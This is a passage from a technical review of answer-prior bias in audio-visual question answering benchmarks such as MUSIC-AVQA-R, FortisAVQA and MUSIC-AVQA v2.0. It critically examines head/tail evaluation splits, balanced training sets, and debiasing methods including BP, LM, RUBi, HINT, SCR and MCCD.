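| Without existential and comparative types | 30% | 56.8 / 35.1 | 52.0 / 37.1 | 56.7 / 44.0 | 69.3 / 59.0 | 71.6 / 62.8 |

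The effect of answer priors is clearest in visual counting. FCNLSTM receives no visual input, yet it answers 61.75% of the head questions correctly, compared with 5.31% of the tail questions. A network that gives the usual answer to each question, perhaps with some help from the sound, would produce this pattern, because tail questions have rare answers. Another baseline, BiLSTM Attn, scores 64.30% on the head and 0.00% on the tail.

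LAVisH receives the pictures, but its scores of 65.53% and 11.13% are only slightly better. Rare counts may also be harder, but that cannot explain most of LAVisH's failures, because QA-TIGER answers 54.59% of the same tail questions correctly. QA-TIGER's advantage may come from better recognition, because it processes the video frames with CLIP, a network trained on a large collection of pictures and captions. This would fit Kervadec and colleagues' finding that image models rely on priors when their vision is uncertain. QA-TIGER still scores 27 points lower on the tail than on the head for visual counting, and 43 points lower for audio-visual counting.

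On existential questions the order is reversed, and FCNLSTM scores 78.52% on the tail against 64.76% on the head. For these questions, the head contains those whose answer is "yes" and the tail those whose answer is "no". A program that ignores the video and answers "no" with probability q scores 1 − q on the head and q on the tail. A tendency to answer "no" therefore raises tail accuracy and lowers head accuracy. Because "no" is correct almost half the time, training on this data does little to discourage that answer. BiLSTM Attn has the opposite tendency, scoring 87.51% on the head and 21.14% on the tail.

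FCNLSTM's head and tail scores add up to 143%, whereas guessing "yes" at a fixed rate would give 100%, so the model must be using some information. It has no pictures with which to check whether a sound comes from a visible instrument, but some existential questions, such as whether there is a voiceover, require only sound. The wording of the questions may supply the rest of the information. Liu and colleagues found that "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions generated from one existential template, but for only about 53% of all existential questions. Unless that template is very uncommon, "no" must be the more common answer across the other existential templates combined. A model that recognises a question's template can use both tendencies to do well on the head and the tail without using pictures. On the original test, all the models score about the same on existential questions (FCNLSTM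 82.01%, STG 81.81% and QA-TIGER 83.10%), so adding pictures evidently helps very little.

On audio-visual comparative questions, which have two answers of similar frequency, a high tail score can be misleading. QA-TIGER has the highest tail score of the five models, 80.47%, but the lowest head score, 37.55%. Its two scores average 59.0%, compared with 57.4% for FCNLSTM and 62.2% for LAVisH. QA-TIGER is strongly biased towards the less common answer and is no better than LAVisH at telling the two cases apart. Newer designs also bring little improvement on these questions in the original test. FCNLSTM scores 62.15% without pictures, QA-TIGER 63.94%, and the more recent model in *AV-Master* (2025) 64.21%, although the *AV-Master* model leads overall with 78.51%.

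The audio-visual location type includes both yes/no questions and questions that ask for the name of an instrument. One of the tail examples that Ma and colleagues print asks what instrument is to the right of the piano. Its answer is rare partly because questions that ask for a name have 22 possible answers. A model has to find the piano and recognise the instrument beside it, which may be easier than answering a yes/no question about whether the first sound came from the left. QA-TIGER's 16-point lead on the tail may therefore reflect a difference between two kinds of task.

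These opposite gaps largely cancel out when the question types are combined. QA-TIGER scores 68.8% on all head questions and 66.5% on all tail questions, a gap of just over two points. Leaving out the three nearly balanced types, as the entropy rule requires, widens the gap to almost nine points. The gap grows from about 6 to 15 points for STG and from about 8 to 22 for FCNLSTM. An average over all nine types can make a model seem almost unaffected by answer frequency even when it gets most counting questions with rare answers wrong.

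### FortisAVQA and the boundary between head and tail

*FortisAVQA and MAVEN* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is an extended version of the 2024 work and presents FortisAVQA as a new dataset. FortisAVQA has the same 211,572 questions, vocabulary size and vote counts as MUSIC-AVQA-R, and the test differs only in the cutoff between head and tail. Results on FortisAVQA therefore do not independently confirm results on MUSIC-AVQA-R.

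Ma and colleagues changed the cutoff between head and tail because a fixed multiple of the average does not suit every distribution. If a type has two answers with similar counts, both are below 1.2 times the average and end up in the tail, unless one makes an exception as the 2024 paper did. Under the new rule, they rank a type's N answers by frequency and find the smallest k at which the ⌊kN⌋ most common answers (kN rounded down) cover at least a share 1 − k of the questions. Those answers form the head.

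In the invented group of 100 questions about roses from the previous section, 60 answers are "red", 20 "white", 10 "pink", 6 "yellow" and 4 "blue". "Red" alone covers 60%, so k would have to be at least 0.4. At k = 0.4 the rule allows two answers in the head, and "red" and "white" cover 80%, more than the required 60%. "White" moves from the tail to the head, and the tail shrinks from 40 questions to 20.

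The rule borrows from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets of answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Here it only sorts answers by frequency and provides no guarantee about a model's predictions. It also never excludes a balanced group. With two answers, k = 0.5 always works, so one answer is labelled "head" and the other "tail" even if they are equally common. FortisAVQA retains the existential type and both comparative types, and their tails are the same size as before.

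In the other types, moving the boundary between head and tail can change the result greatly. The tail of visual counting grows from about 11% to 26% of the questions, and FCNLSTM's tail accuracy rises from 5.31% to 34.96%. Its overall accuracy on visual counting stays at 55.4%, so the model's answers are probably the same and only the head and tail labels have changed. On audio-visual location questions, FCNLSTM's accuracy was 10.6 points higher on the tail than on the head under the old rule, but is 4.1 points lower under the new rule.

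The two papers also show how much tail accuracy can vary between training runs. On existential questions with the answer "no", LAVisH scores 79.46% in the 2024 paper and 41.53% in the 2025 paper, although the questions and the boundary for this type have not changed. Its score on the original MUSIC-AVQA test also differs, at 73.76% in one paper and 71.13% in the other, so these are different runs of the model. The two runs differ by 38 points on this tail but by only 2.6 points on the original test. Ma and colleagues give no error bars in the 2024 paper, explaining that repeating the experiments would take too long because a single pass through the training data takes STG almost 12 hours.

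### The fall from the original test

STG scores 71.52% on the original test and 52.80% on MUSIC-AVQA-R, below FCNLSTM's 54.12%. The score on the original test is reliable, as Tran and colleagues got 71.26% when they retrained the model.

Almost all of STG's 19-point drop must come from the new wording, not from a larger share of rare answers. Ma and colleagues kept all nine question types and nearly all the rephrasings, so rare answers should make up about the same share of the test as before. The mix of types shifted slightly, but if STG had kept its original accuracy on each type, it would have scored about 71.8% on the new mix.

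New wording can lower a model's accuracy even if the model does not rely on answer priors. A network that learns its vocabulary only from the training questions will not have learned most of the 465 words in the new test. QA-TIGER, which encodes questions with CLIP and so has a much larger vocabulary, falls by 9.6 points, from 77.62% to 67.99%. TSPM, which also uses CLIP, falls by 10.5 points, and LAVisH falls by 16. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. FCNLSTM falls by just 6.2 points, but it had less accuracy to lose, since its original score of 60.34% was not far above what STG achieved from the question alone.

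The head-tail gap is measured entirely on rephrased questions, and rephrasing may itself weaken the priors. Suppose that a model has learned to answer "simultaneously" when it sees the exact wording of the template that asks which of several identical instruments sounds first. A paraphrase will then make the model lose correct answers in the head. This may be why QA-TIGER's accuracy on temporal questions falls from 69.59% to about 48%, with only 36.85% on the head. Its 62.96% on the tail would then be due less to the model resisting the prior than to the new wording no longer triggering it.

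Neither paper reports separate head and tail scores for the same models on both the original 9,129 questions and their rephrased versions. The change in each group's score would show the effect of the new wording, and the gap between head and tail under the original wording would show how much models lose on rare answers when the priors are intact. Both papers describe the head as "in-distribution", which is true of its answers but not of its wording.

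### Coarse groups and repeated questions

MUSIC-AVQA-R has only nine groups, compared with about 37,000 in GQA's validation data, and most of the nine combine several question templates. An answer can therefore be rare for its template but common in its group.

Suppose a question type consists of 100 questions of the form "Is there a cello sound?" and 100 questions that ask how many instruments are playing. The first template has 76 "yes" answers and 24 "no" answers, as in the real data, and the second has ten possible numbers. The type then has 12 answers for 200 questions, an average of 16.7 questions per answer, which puts the head/tail boundary at 20. "No" occurs 24 times, so it belongs to the head. But a model that has learned to answer "yes" to the first template will get all 24 wrong, which lowers its head accuracy.

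Conversely, a "no" to an existential question counts as a tail answer even if it is the usual answer to its template. Both kinds of mislabelling tend to narrow the gap between head and tail, so a small gap on MUSIC-AVQA-R is weak evidence that a model does not rely on priors. A large gap is more informative, though a difference in difficulty between templates could also produce one. Since every rephrased question comes from one of 33 templates, applying the head-tail rule to each template separately would reduce the problem without new data.

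Ma and colleagues' test set contains about 23 versions of each question, which share a video and a correct answer. If a model cannot pick out the fourth bagpipe in a recording, it will probably fail on most of the versions that ask how many there are. The extra versions therefore measure how well a model copes with different wording, and add much less information about how well it handles rare answers. This weakens Ma and colleagues' argument that their much larger set allows more precise evaluation than GQA-OOD's test set, which they criticise as too small at 2,796 questions.

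The tail of visual counting has about 3,100 questions, but these are versions of only about 134 original questions. If all 3,100 were independent, a score near 55% would have a standard error of 0.9 points. If all versions of a question succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be 4.3 points. The true value lies between these, since models sometimes change their answer when the wording changes, as Ma and colleagues observed in their own generative model, MAVEN. QA-TIGER's seven-point lead over TSPM on these questions is therefore less certain than it would be with 3,100 independent questions. Results on different questions about the same video are also correlated.

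The figure of 134 is approximate because the published counts are slightly inconsistent. Visual location questions have about 27 versions per original and existential questions slightly more than 25, although the tool produced only 25 versions of each question. Some rephrasings may have been assigned the wrong type, or the printed counts may contain errors. Counting only originals, MUSIC-AVQA-R still has about 3,200 tail questions, three times as many as the 1,063 in GQA-OOD's test split.

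## Balanced and biased versions of the same test

Scoring rare answers separately leaves the skew in the training data. The alternative is to change the data so that no answer dominates, then compare models trained and tested with and without the skew.

Researchers first tried this with photographs. VQA v2 pairs similar pictures that have different answers to the same question, so a model that ignores the picture gets at most one of the two right. GQA started with a large surplus of generated questions and discarded some to make the answer frequencies more even. MUSIC-AVQA has only about 46,000 questions and no such surplus, so Liu and colleagues added new material to create MUSIC-AVQA v2.0.

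### What Liu and colleagues added

They targeted the 15 templates they had classed as biased. They wanted the two answers to yes-or-no questions to be almost equally common, but for questions with many possible answers, they wanted only to prevent any single answer from dominating.

Liu and colleagues added 8,136 questions, increasing the number of questions by 17.8%, and 1,204 real videos, 715 of which show three or more instruments. Three people checked each new question, and it was kept only if all three agreed. The conference version of the paper gives 1,230 new videos instead of 1,204, which probably explains why later descriptions of the dataset differ. *Multi-Modal Scene Graph with Kolmogorov-Arnold Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2025) gives a total of 10,492 videos, while You and colleagues give 10,518.

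The table shows the effect on audio counting questions, with example instruments filled in.

| Template | Answer | Share before | Questions added | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cello sound? | "yes" | 76.0% | 794 | 52.5% |
| Are there ukulele and violin sounds? | "yes" | 78.8% | 423 | 61.5% |
| How many different instruments sound in the video? | "1" or "2" | over 89% | 572 | 61% |

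The second template is still slightly above the 60% limit that Liu and colleagues used to identify skew.

Other question types required different methods. For "Is this sound from the instrument in the video?", where 90% of the answers were "yes", Liu and colleagues made 794 videos with the wrong soundtrack. In half of them, the substitute instrument came from the same family (strings, woodwind, brass or percussion) as the one in the video, so that the mismatch would not always be obvious. For the template that asks which of several identical instruments plays first, they found 203 more videos and flipped videos horizontally, which turns the answer "left" into "right". The share of "simultaneously" answers fell from 74% to 41%.

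The question "Is there a voiceover?" was skewed towards "no", the opposite of the skew in the matching-sound template, and its labels were also inconsistent. Some of the original annotators had counted only human voices, and others had counted any off-screen sound. Liu and colleagues adopted the second definition and corrected 169 of the 1,278 training labels they checked. The share of "no" answers fell from 79.6% to 68%, which was still unbalanced, so they added 456 questions with the answer "yes".

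### Two training sets and two test sets

Liu and colleagues drew biased and balanced sets from the enlarged dataset to measure the effect of the skew. The balanced test set is a sample of 10,819 questions, 20% of the total. The biased test set consists of 9,119 of these questions, chosen so that each answer is about as common as in the original MUSIC-AVQA. Tran and colleagues later used both versions to test confidence too.

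The biased training set comes from the remaining questions. For each template, it includes every question with the most common answer and enough of the others to restore the original proportions. Suppose 410 of the remaining questions for one template have the answer "simultaneously" and 590 have other answers. If the original ratio was 74 to 26, the biased set keeps all 410 but only 410 × 26/74 ≈ 144 of the others. The balanced training set is a sample of the same total size, 31,513 questions, so a difference in results between the two cannot be due to the amount of data.

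Liu and colleagues trained STG and LAVisH on each set and tested all four resulting models on both test sets. Because the biased test is part of the balanced one, their scores also reveal how each model did on the 1,700 questions that only the balanced test contains:

accuracy on the 1,700 = (10,819 × balanced score − 9,119 × biased score) / 1,700.

These are questions whose answers the balancing had made more common, such as "no" in a template where most answers used to be "yes".

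| Model | Training set | Biased test | Balanced test | The 1,700 extra questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | biased | 73.07% | 69.40% | about 50% |
| STG | balanced | 72.01% | 71.15% | about 67% |
| LAVisH | biased | 74.59% | 70.39% | about 48% |
| LAVisH | balanced | 74.00% | 73.35% | about 70% |

Comparing training sets on the same test shows the harm done by biased training. On the balanced test, STG scores 1.75 points lower and LAVisH 2.96 points lower when trained on biased data. These overall differences are small because the balanced and biased tests share most of their questions. On the 1,700 extra questions, the models trained on biased data score 17 and 22 points lower.

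Scoring the same model on both tests shows how much the biased test rewards learning the prior. After biased training, STG scores 3.67 points higher on the biased test than on the balanced one, and LAVisH scores 4.20 points higher. Part of this gap has another source, since the models also score higher on the biased test after balanced training, by 0.86 points for STG and 0.65 for LAVisH. This is presumably because the extra questions in the balanced test are somewhat harder. Subtracting these differences leaves about 2.8 points for STG and 3.6 for LAVisH.

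The effect is largest on existential questions. After biased training, LAVisH answers 84.79% of them correctly on the biased test and 68.11% on the balanced one. After balanced training the scores are 75.36% and 72.04%. (The paper also prints 75.36% for STG in the same position, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained on the original data overfit to its biases. The results fit that account, but they would look similar if the models used the prior only when the evidence was unclear, as with the blurred rose. The four combinations measure how much performance drops when a learned prior stops being valid, but not whether the models used the video before falling back on the prior.

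Differences on single question types are less reliable than differences in overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues also trained LAVisH on the entire balanced training set of about 36,700 questions. Its accuracy on the balanced test hardly changed overall (73.18%, compared with 73.35% after training on the smaller set), but fell from 63.14% to 58.48% on audio comparative questions. Much of this drop is probably variation between training runs, because more data of the same kind should not lower accuracy that much. For the same reason, STG's two-point drop on temporal questions is weak evidence that balanced training made it worse at them.

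### Newer models on v2.0

Liu and colleagues also proposed their own model, LAST-Att, trained on the full balanced set. It adds to LAVisH a second audio network, pretrained on a large collection of sounds, and a module that compares each part of the picture with each part of the sound's spectrogram. LAST-Att scores 75.44% on the balanced test, 2.26 points above LAVisH and 4.42 above STG. Most of the gain seems to come from the comparison module, since LAVisH with that module alone reaches 75.32%.

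*Question-Aware Gaussian Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* gives all four combinations for QA-TIGER. Kim and Baek (2026) do the same in *Q-TriM* for a model that combines text, picture and sound in one step instead of a long series of layers.

| Model | Training set | Biased test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAST-Att | balanced | 75.45% | 75.44% |
| QA-TIGER | biased | 76.93% | 73.91% |
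| QA-TIGER | balanced | 76.57% | 76.43% |
| Q-TriM | biased | 78.40% | 75.31% |
| Q-TriM | balanced | 76.92% | 76.29% |

After biased training, even the better models, QA-TIGER and Q-TriM, score about three points lower on the balanced test than on the biased one. By the same calculation as before, QA-TIGER answers about 58% of the 1,700 extra questions correctly after biased training and about 76% after balanced training. For Q-TriM, the figures are about 59% and 73%.

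The ranking of the two models also depends on the training set. Q-TriM leads by about 1.4 points on both tests after biased training, but after balanced training it is 0.35 points ahead on the biased test and 0.14 points behind on the balanced one. Comparing the models only after biased training would therefore overstate Q-TriM's advantage.

The training sets in these later comparisons may differ in size. In both papers, the balanced-training scores for STG and LAVisH come from the runs on the full set, while the biased-training scores come from the smaller set. The difference hardly matters for these two models, because the extra data did not raise their scores. The QA-TIGER paper lists 37,408 training questions for v2.0, so QA-TIGER's balanced run may also have used more data than its biased run.

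### Skew that balancing leaves or creates

Balancing evens out answers only within the groups in which they are counted. Liu and colleagues counted answers for each template, without separating the instruments that fill its slots. A template could therefore look balanced even if the answer to "Is there a violin in the entire video?" was usually "yes" and the answer to the same question about a bagpipe was usually "no". GQA's local groups would separate these two questions.

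Some question templates also remain skewed. In the visual question about how many types of instrument are present, the combined share of "1" and "2" answers fell only from 91% to 80%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some counting templates are still biased towards small numbers, because performances with many different instruments are hard to find.

Adding videos can also create new regularities. To balance "Is there a flute in the entire video?", where 78.4% of the answers were "yes", Liu and colleagues added 794 questions with the answer "no", all based on newly collected videos. The answers for the original videos are still as skewed. A model that could tell the two sources apart might answer "yes" for the original videos and "no" for the new ones, and be right more than 78.4% of the time without looking for a flute. The sources differ visibly, since most of the new videos show larger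 groups. Across the whole dataset, the share of videos in the category "other ensembles" rose from 14.8% to 21.0%. It is unknown whether any model has learned this shortcut.

The change of scenes also makes the gain from balanced training harder to interpret. The balanced training set contains more rare answers, but probably also more large ensembles and mismatched soundtracks. Some of the trained model's advantage on the 1,700 extra questions may come from training on such material rather than from a weaker prior. The biased test also differs from the original MUSIC-AVQA test. In Liu and colleagues' own runs, STG rises from 71.25% on the original to 73.07% on the biased version, while LAVisH falls from 77.17% to 74.59%.

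A stricter test in the same paper controls for the exact wording of the question. Liu and colleagues picked 1,643 pairs of yes-or-no questions from the balanced test. The questions in each pair are identical, including the instruments they name, but concern different videos and have opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that relies on the question alone would score zero. Random guessing would score 25%.

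LAST-Att scores 58.86%, LAVisH 54.47% and STG 52.4%. These results are less alarming than they look, because a model must answer both questions in a pair correctly. If its successes on the two questions were independent, LAST-Att's score would correspond to about 77% accuracy on single questions (0.767² ≈ 0.588), close to its overall accuracy. A model can't get both questions right by relying on a prior tied to the words, even one tied to a particular instrument. But it could still use the shortcut based on old and new videos, which would help whenever the "yes" video is old and the "no" video is new.

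### Should the training data be balanced?

Ma and colleagues deliberately kept the training data skewed when they built MUSIC-AVQA-R. They argue that completely clean training data is very hard to obtain, and they want to encourage researchers to develop bias-resistant training methods instead of searching for balanced data. They made the same choice for FortisAVQA.

The experience with v2.0 supports their premise. After more than 8,000 carefully checked additions, some templates are still skewed, and the additions introduced new regularities. Even so, partial balancing improved accuracy on the 1,700 extra questions by 14 to 22 points in the four models tested with both training sets, and lowered it by 0.4 to 1.5 points on the biased test. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how often the less common answers will be correct where the system is used.

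A better reason to keep a skewed training set is that researchers can find out whether a model resists a prior only if its training data contained one. A high score after balanced training shows that the model does well without a strong prior to learn, but it is little evidence of what the model would do with ordinary, uneven data. Liu and colleagues' design allows for this because it includes both a biased and a balanced training set.

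The remaining disagreement is about whether to put effort into debiasing methods or balanced data, and the v2.0 sets would allow a direct comparison. One could train a model with a debiasing method on the 31,513 biased questions, train the same model normally on the 31,513 balanced ones, and score both on the balanced test. To match the benefit of balanced data, the debiasing method would have to add 1.75 points for STG or 2.96 for LAVisH, without the additional examples of rare answers that the balanced set contains.

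## Experiments that train models against dataset bias

Debiasing methods use the same skewed data but change the training so that a model relies less on answer priors. If such a method works as intended, the model should less often give a common answer when the correct one is rare, and its accuracy on rare answers should rise. Its accuracy on common answers may fall a little, because the prior is a good guess when the picture is unclear. When tests score common and rare answers separately, the results often contradict these predictions.

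### How BP, LM and RUBi absorb the prior

Three well-known methods for answering questions about images train the main model alongside a separate component that supplies the prior, so the main model doesn't have to learn it. The researchers remove that component before testing.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe two of the methods, bias product (BP) and learned-mixin (LM). BP takes the probabilities b from a "bias-only" model, which sees only the type of question, and multiplies them by the main model's probabilities p:

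combined probability of an answer ∝ p × b.

Training adjusts the main model until the combined probabilities fit the correct answers. Suppose 90% of the training answers to one type of question are "yes". If the picture is uninformative, the main model can output 50% for each answer, and its product with the prior will still be 90% "yes" and 10% "no", so learning to prefer "yes" would not improve the fit. When the correct answer is "no", the main model must give "no" more than 90% to outweigh the prior, so these rare cases affect its training most.

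The product is exact only if the question type and the rest of the example are independent once the answer is known (and if one also divides by the overall frequency of each answer, which Clark and colleagues leave out because they want to remove it). LM relaxes the independence assumption by letting the main model set a weight g for each example:

combined probability ∝ p × b^g.

With g = 1 this is the same as BP, and with g = 0 the prior has no effect. The method fails if the main model learns the prior itself and sets g to zero, so a variant adds a penalty that keeps the bias component's output uneven.

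Clark and colleagues showed why the weight matters in an experiment on a text task with three possible labels. They added a word to each example that usually hinted at the correct label, and a second word that marked the cases where the hint was random. In those cases, an unbiased model should assign the hinted label a probability of 33% on average. BP assigned it 22.5%, because its main model had learned to subtract the prior when the second word marked it as unreliable. LM assigned it 34.5%.

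RUBi (Cadène, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) uses a question-only network instead of fixed statistics. This network trains alongside the main model and reduces the influence of questions it can answer without the image.

### Higher on VQA-CP, lower on GQA-OOD

Kervadec and colleagues added each method to UpDown and tested it on GQA-OOD. They compared the results with scores on VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2. Each dataset requires a newly trained model.

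| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD head | GQA-OOD tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 63.5% | 40.1% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| with RUBi | 61.2% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| with LM | 56.4% | 52.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% |
| with BP | 63.2% | 39.9% | 34.5% | 30.8% |

LM adds almost 12 points on VQA-CP but loses 10 points on the GQA-OOD tail, where a debiasing method should help most. RUBi also gains on VQA-CP and loses on the GQA-OOD tail, while BP loses on the tail without gaining on VQA-CP. All three also lose accuracy on the GQA-OOD head. The gap between head and tail narrows, from 7.0 points to 3.7 with LM, but only because head accuracy falls further than tail accuracy.

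The methods weaken the prior. With BP and LM, and to a lesser extent RUBi, accuracy depends less on how rare the answer is, and the models give head answers to tail questions less often. But accuracy on the very rarest answers hardly changes, because when the models stop giving a common answer to these questions, they usually give another wrong one.

Part of the conflict comes from VQA-CP, where, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* showed, models can score higher by avoiding the usual training answer. The overcorrection that Clark and colleagues observed in BP would therefore help on VQA-CP, though it would cause errors on most data. They also report choosing the strength of LM's extra penalty on the test set, because no suitable validation data existed. The 52.0% apparently comes from the version of LM with this penalty. On GQA, Kervadec and colleagues left the penalty out because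 LM did better without it, so the two LM scores in the table come from slightly different methods.

The prior for BP on GQA is also more specific, because Kervadec and colleagues computed it from local groups, such as questions about the color of roses, rather than from broad question types. If almost every training answer in a group is "red", the product is already correct before the main model has learned anything, so the model learns very little from those examples. This may be why BP lowers accuracy on the head by 15 points, though no experiment has isolated the cause.

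Another possible explanation is that RUBi may lose useful information when its question-only branch is removed for testing. When Kervadec and colleagues tested a variant that kept the branch, accuracy returned to 49.4% on the head and 42.1% on the tail, about the same as plain UpDown. The branch contains a preference for the most common answer, but also the information that a question about color calls for a color, which helps with rare answers too.

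### Training on random image regions

Other methods aim to make models rely on the relevant part of the picture. HINT uses maps of the regions that people consider important, and trains the model so that its answer is most sensitive to changes in those regions. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Both raise UpDown's score on VQA-CP v2 by eight or nine points.

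In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with wrong guidance. In one version they inverted the importance scores, so that the model learned to attend to irrelevant regions. In a second they assigned random scores once, and in a third they assigned new random scores in every pass through the data. The table gives averages over five runs.

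| Training | VQA-CP v2, training questions | VQA-CP v2, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random regions, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random regions, fixed | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
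| Training 1% of examples toward zero scores | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

On the VQA-CP test, the kind of region made no measurable difference. The models also answered largely the same questions correctly. The results of HINT with relevant regions matched those of its irrelevant and random versions on 90% to 92% of questions, and those of plain UpDown on 84%.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training works by weakening the priors the model learned in training, regardless of which image regions are used. To test this, they dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, toward zero. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training examples raised VQA-CP accuracy to 48.9%, about as much as HINT or SCR did.

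Accuracy on new VQA v2 questions also fell, by two to five points, so the fall in training accuracy doesn't simply mean that the model memorises less. The methods reduce accuracy wherever the usual priors hold. Relevant regions limited this loss slightly for HINT. They also improved grounding, but only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on a region that people considered relevant. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy along with test accuracy. Their design is also a useful control for any debiasing method, because it tests whether the gain disappears when the guidance is meaningless.

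### MCCD for questions about video and sound

BP, LM and RUBi target priors in the question. An audio-visual model can also guess an answer from the sound or the video alone, such as "one" for a solo performance. Ma and colleagues designed multifaceted cycle collaborative debiasing (MCCD) to counter bias from the question, the sound and the video, and tested it on MUSIC-AVQA-R.

Their model produces a fused output from the question, sound and pictures together. During training, three small networks also produce outputs from the question alone, the sound alone and the pictures alone. MCCD adds two terms to the usual training loss. The first pushes the fused output away from the other three:

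L_d = (α / 3K) × Σ (1/d_a + 1/d_v + 1/d_q).

The sum runs over the K examples in a training batch. d_a, d_v and d_q are the distances from the fused output to the sound, picture and question outputs. The penalty is large when an output is close to the fused one and shrinks as the distance between them grows.

The second term, called cycle guidance, keeps the three single-source outputs similar to one another:

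L_c = (β / 2) × (KL(q, a) + KL(a, v) + KL(v, q)).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The reasoning is that no single source is enough to choose the answer, so none of the three outputs should stand out. The three networks are removed for testing, as in RUBi.

MCCD's published loss compares only the fused output with the correct answer, so the single-source outputs don't have to predict answers. The question-only network could satisfy its two loss terms with outputs that have little to do with the answer prior, whereas the bias-only model in BP represents real answer frequencies. Training a version of MCCD that pushes the fused output away from random scores would show whether this matters, much as random regions did for HINT. Ma and colleagues' published ablations, which remove parts of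 the method and retrain, do not include this test.

#### Results on common and rare answers

The complete model scores 66.95% on MUSIC-AVQA-R, 9.32 points above LAVisH, the best earlier model in the comparison. The ablations show how much of this gain comes from MCCD.

| Version | Original test | Shifted test, head | Shifted test, tail | Shifted test, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 72.20% | 72.24% | 59.39% | 66.95% |
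| Without the question distance | 72.34% | 71.72% | 57.47% | 65.86% |
| Without the picture distance | 72.37% | 68.34% | 57.43% | 63.85% |
| Without the sound distance | 71.76% | 66.05% | 55.61% | 61.75% |
| Without all three distances | 71.48% | 70.09% | 57.25% | 64.80% |
| Without cycle guidance | 72.45% | 71.40% | 57.98% | 65.87% |

Cycle guidance helps on shifted data, as one would hope. Removing it lowers accuracy on the shifted test from 66.95% to 65.87%, with a loss of 1.4 points on the tail and 0.8 on the head. Accuracy on the original test rises slightly, from 72.20% to 72.45%.

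The distance terms fit the debiasing account less well. Removing all three lowers accuracy by 2.15 points on the head and 2.14 on the tail, so they help common and rare answers about equally. Better handling of reworded questions would produce that result, since both groups contain them. Oddly, removing only the sound distance lowers accuracy more than removing all three, so either the terms interact in some unexplained way or results vary considerably between training runs. The model still scores 64.80% without the distance terms, so most of its lead over LAVisH must come from something else.

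The head and tail scores in the ablations are not directly comparable with those calculated earlier for other models. The ablation scores imply that 59% of the questions belong to the head, whereas the scores by question type imply 65%. A weighted average of the scores by question type gives the complete model about 70.0% on the head and 61.2% on the tail.

#### MCCD added to existing models

Ma and colleagues also added MCCD to existing models and report that it improved 11 of 13 on the shifted test. The count seems to include their own model, since the results list 12 others, 10 of which improve. The gains are small, with a median change of about 0.6 points. LAVisH gains the most, 1.6 points, which is less than the difference between its two published runs on the original test. FCNLSTM's gain may be an error, because its published total rises from 54.12% to 54.55% but its scores by question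 type imply a fall to about 53.6%.

When results are averaged over question types, weighted by size, MCCD raises head accuracy by about 0.9 points and lowers tail accuracy by about 0.5 points on average across the 12 models. For MCAN, head accuracy rises by 2.4 points and tail accuracy falls by 2.8. Weaker reliance on priors should produce the opposite pattern.

Without the nearly balanced existential and comparative question types, the average change on the tail is close to zero, and LAVisH accounts for nearly all the gains. Its tail accuracy on the remaining types rises from 44% to about 50%, including an increase from 11.13% to 40.56% on visual counting. This would be a strong result if repeated runs reproduced it.

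Later models have outperformed MCCD mainly by changing how the network combines sound, pictures and text. QA-TIGER leads the MCCD model by about one point overall and by about five points on rare answers, with the same weighting. Kim and Baek report 70.89% for Q-TriM, and *AV-Master* reports a gain of 3.20 points on the same test. Q-TriM beats the MCCD model on both common and rare answers to audio counting questions (85.68% and 76.12%, compared with 84.32% and 67.23%). It also leads on both for audio-visual counting, but it scores 81.43% on common answers and only 44.21% on rare ones. Better recognition of the video may therefore raise accuracy on rare answers as much as an explicit penalty on bias. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the MCCD model uses older networks to process pictures and sound.

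### MAVEN and generative training

*FortisAVQA and MAVEN* adapts MCCD to a generative model. MAVEN builds on VITA, an open model that accepts text, pictures and sound, with Mixtral 8×7B as its language component. The original VITA could not process a written question, video and soundtrack together, so Ma and colleagues trained it further to do so.

MAVEN trains one model with four different instructions and has no separate bias networks. One instruction is to answer from all the material, and the other three are to answer from the question, the pictures or the sound alone. The loss again pushes the first output away from the other three, while keeping those three similar to one another.

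Ma and colleagues also replaced the distance in the first term with KL divergence between probabilities. Adding the same number to every score in the fused output can increase its distance from the other outputs without changing the softmax probabilities, so the earlier penalty could fall without any change in the model's answers. KL divergence between probabilities does not change with such shifts.

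Because testing a large model is expensive, the group tested on only 2,123 questions, 1% of FortisAVQA. MCCD raised accuracy from 72.92% to 74.66%, a gain of about 37 questions. On a sample of 933 questions from the original test, it raised accuracy from 74.60% to 76.21%, a gain of about 15 questions.

The ablations start from a lower score, 69.90%, so they cannot directly explain the result of 74.66%. In these runs, removing all the divergence terms raises head accuracy from 72.14% to 72.77% and lowers tail accuracy from 65.33% to 63.81%. This would mean that MCCD lowers head accuracy slightly and raises tail accuracy more, as intended, but the tail gain amounts to only about 11 of 698 questions. Removing only the sound term lowers tail accuracy to 50.57%, which is again hard to reconcile with the small effect of removing all the terms.

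### Adding rare combinations and balancing the classifier

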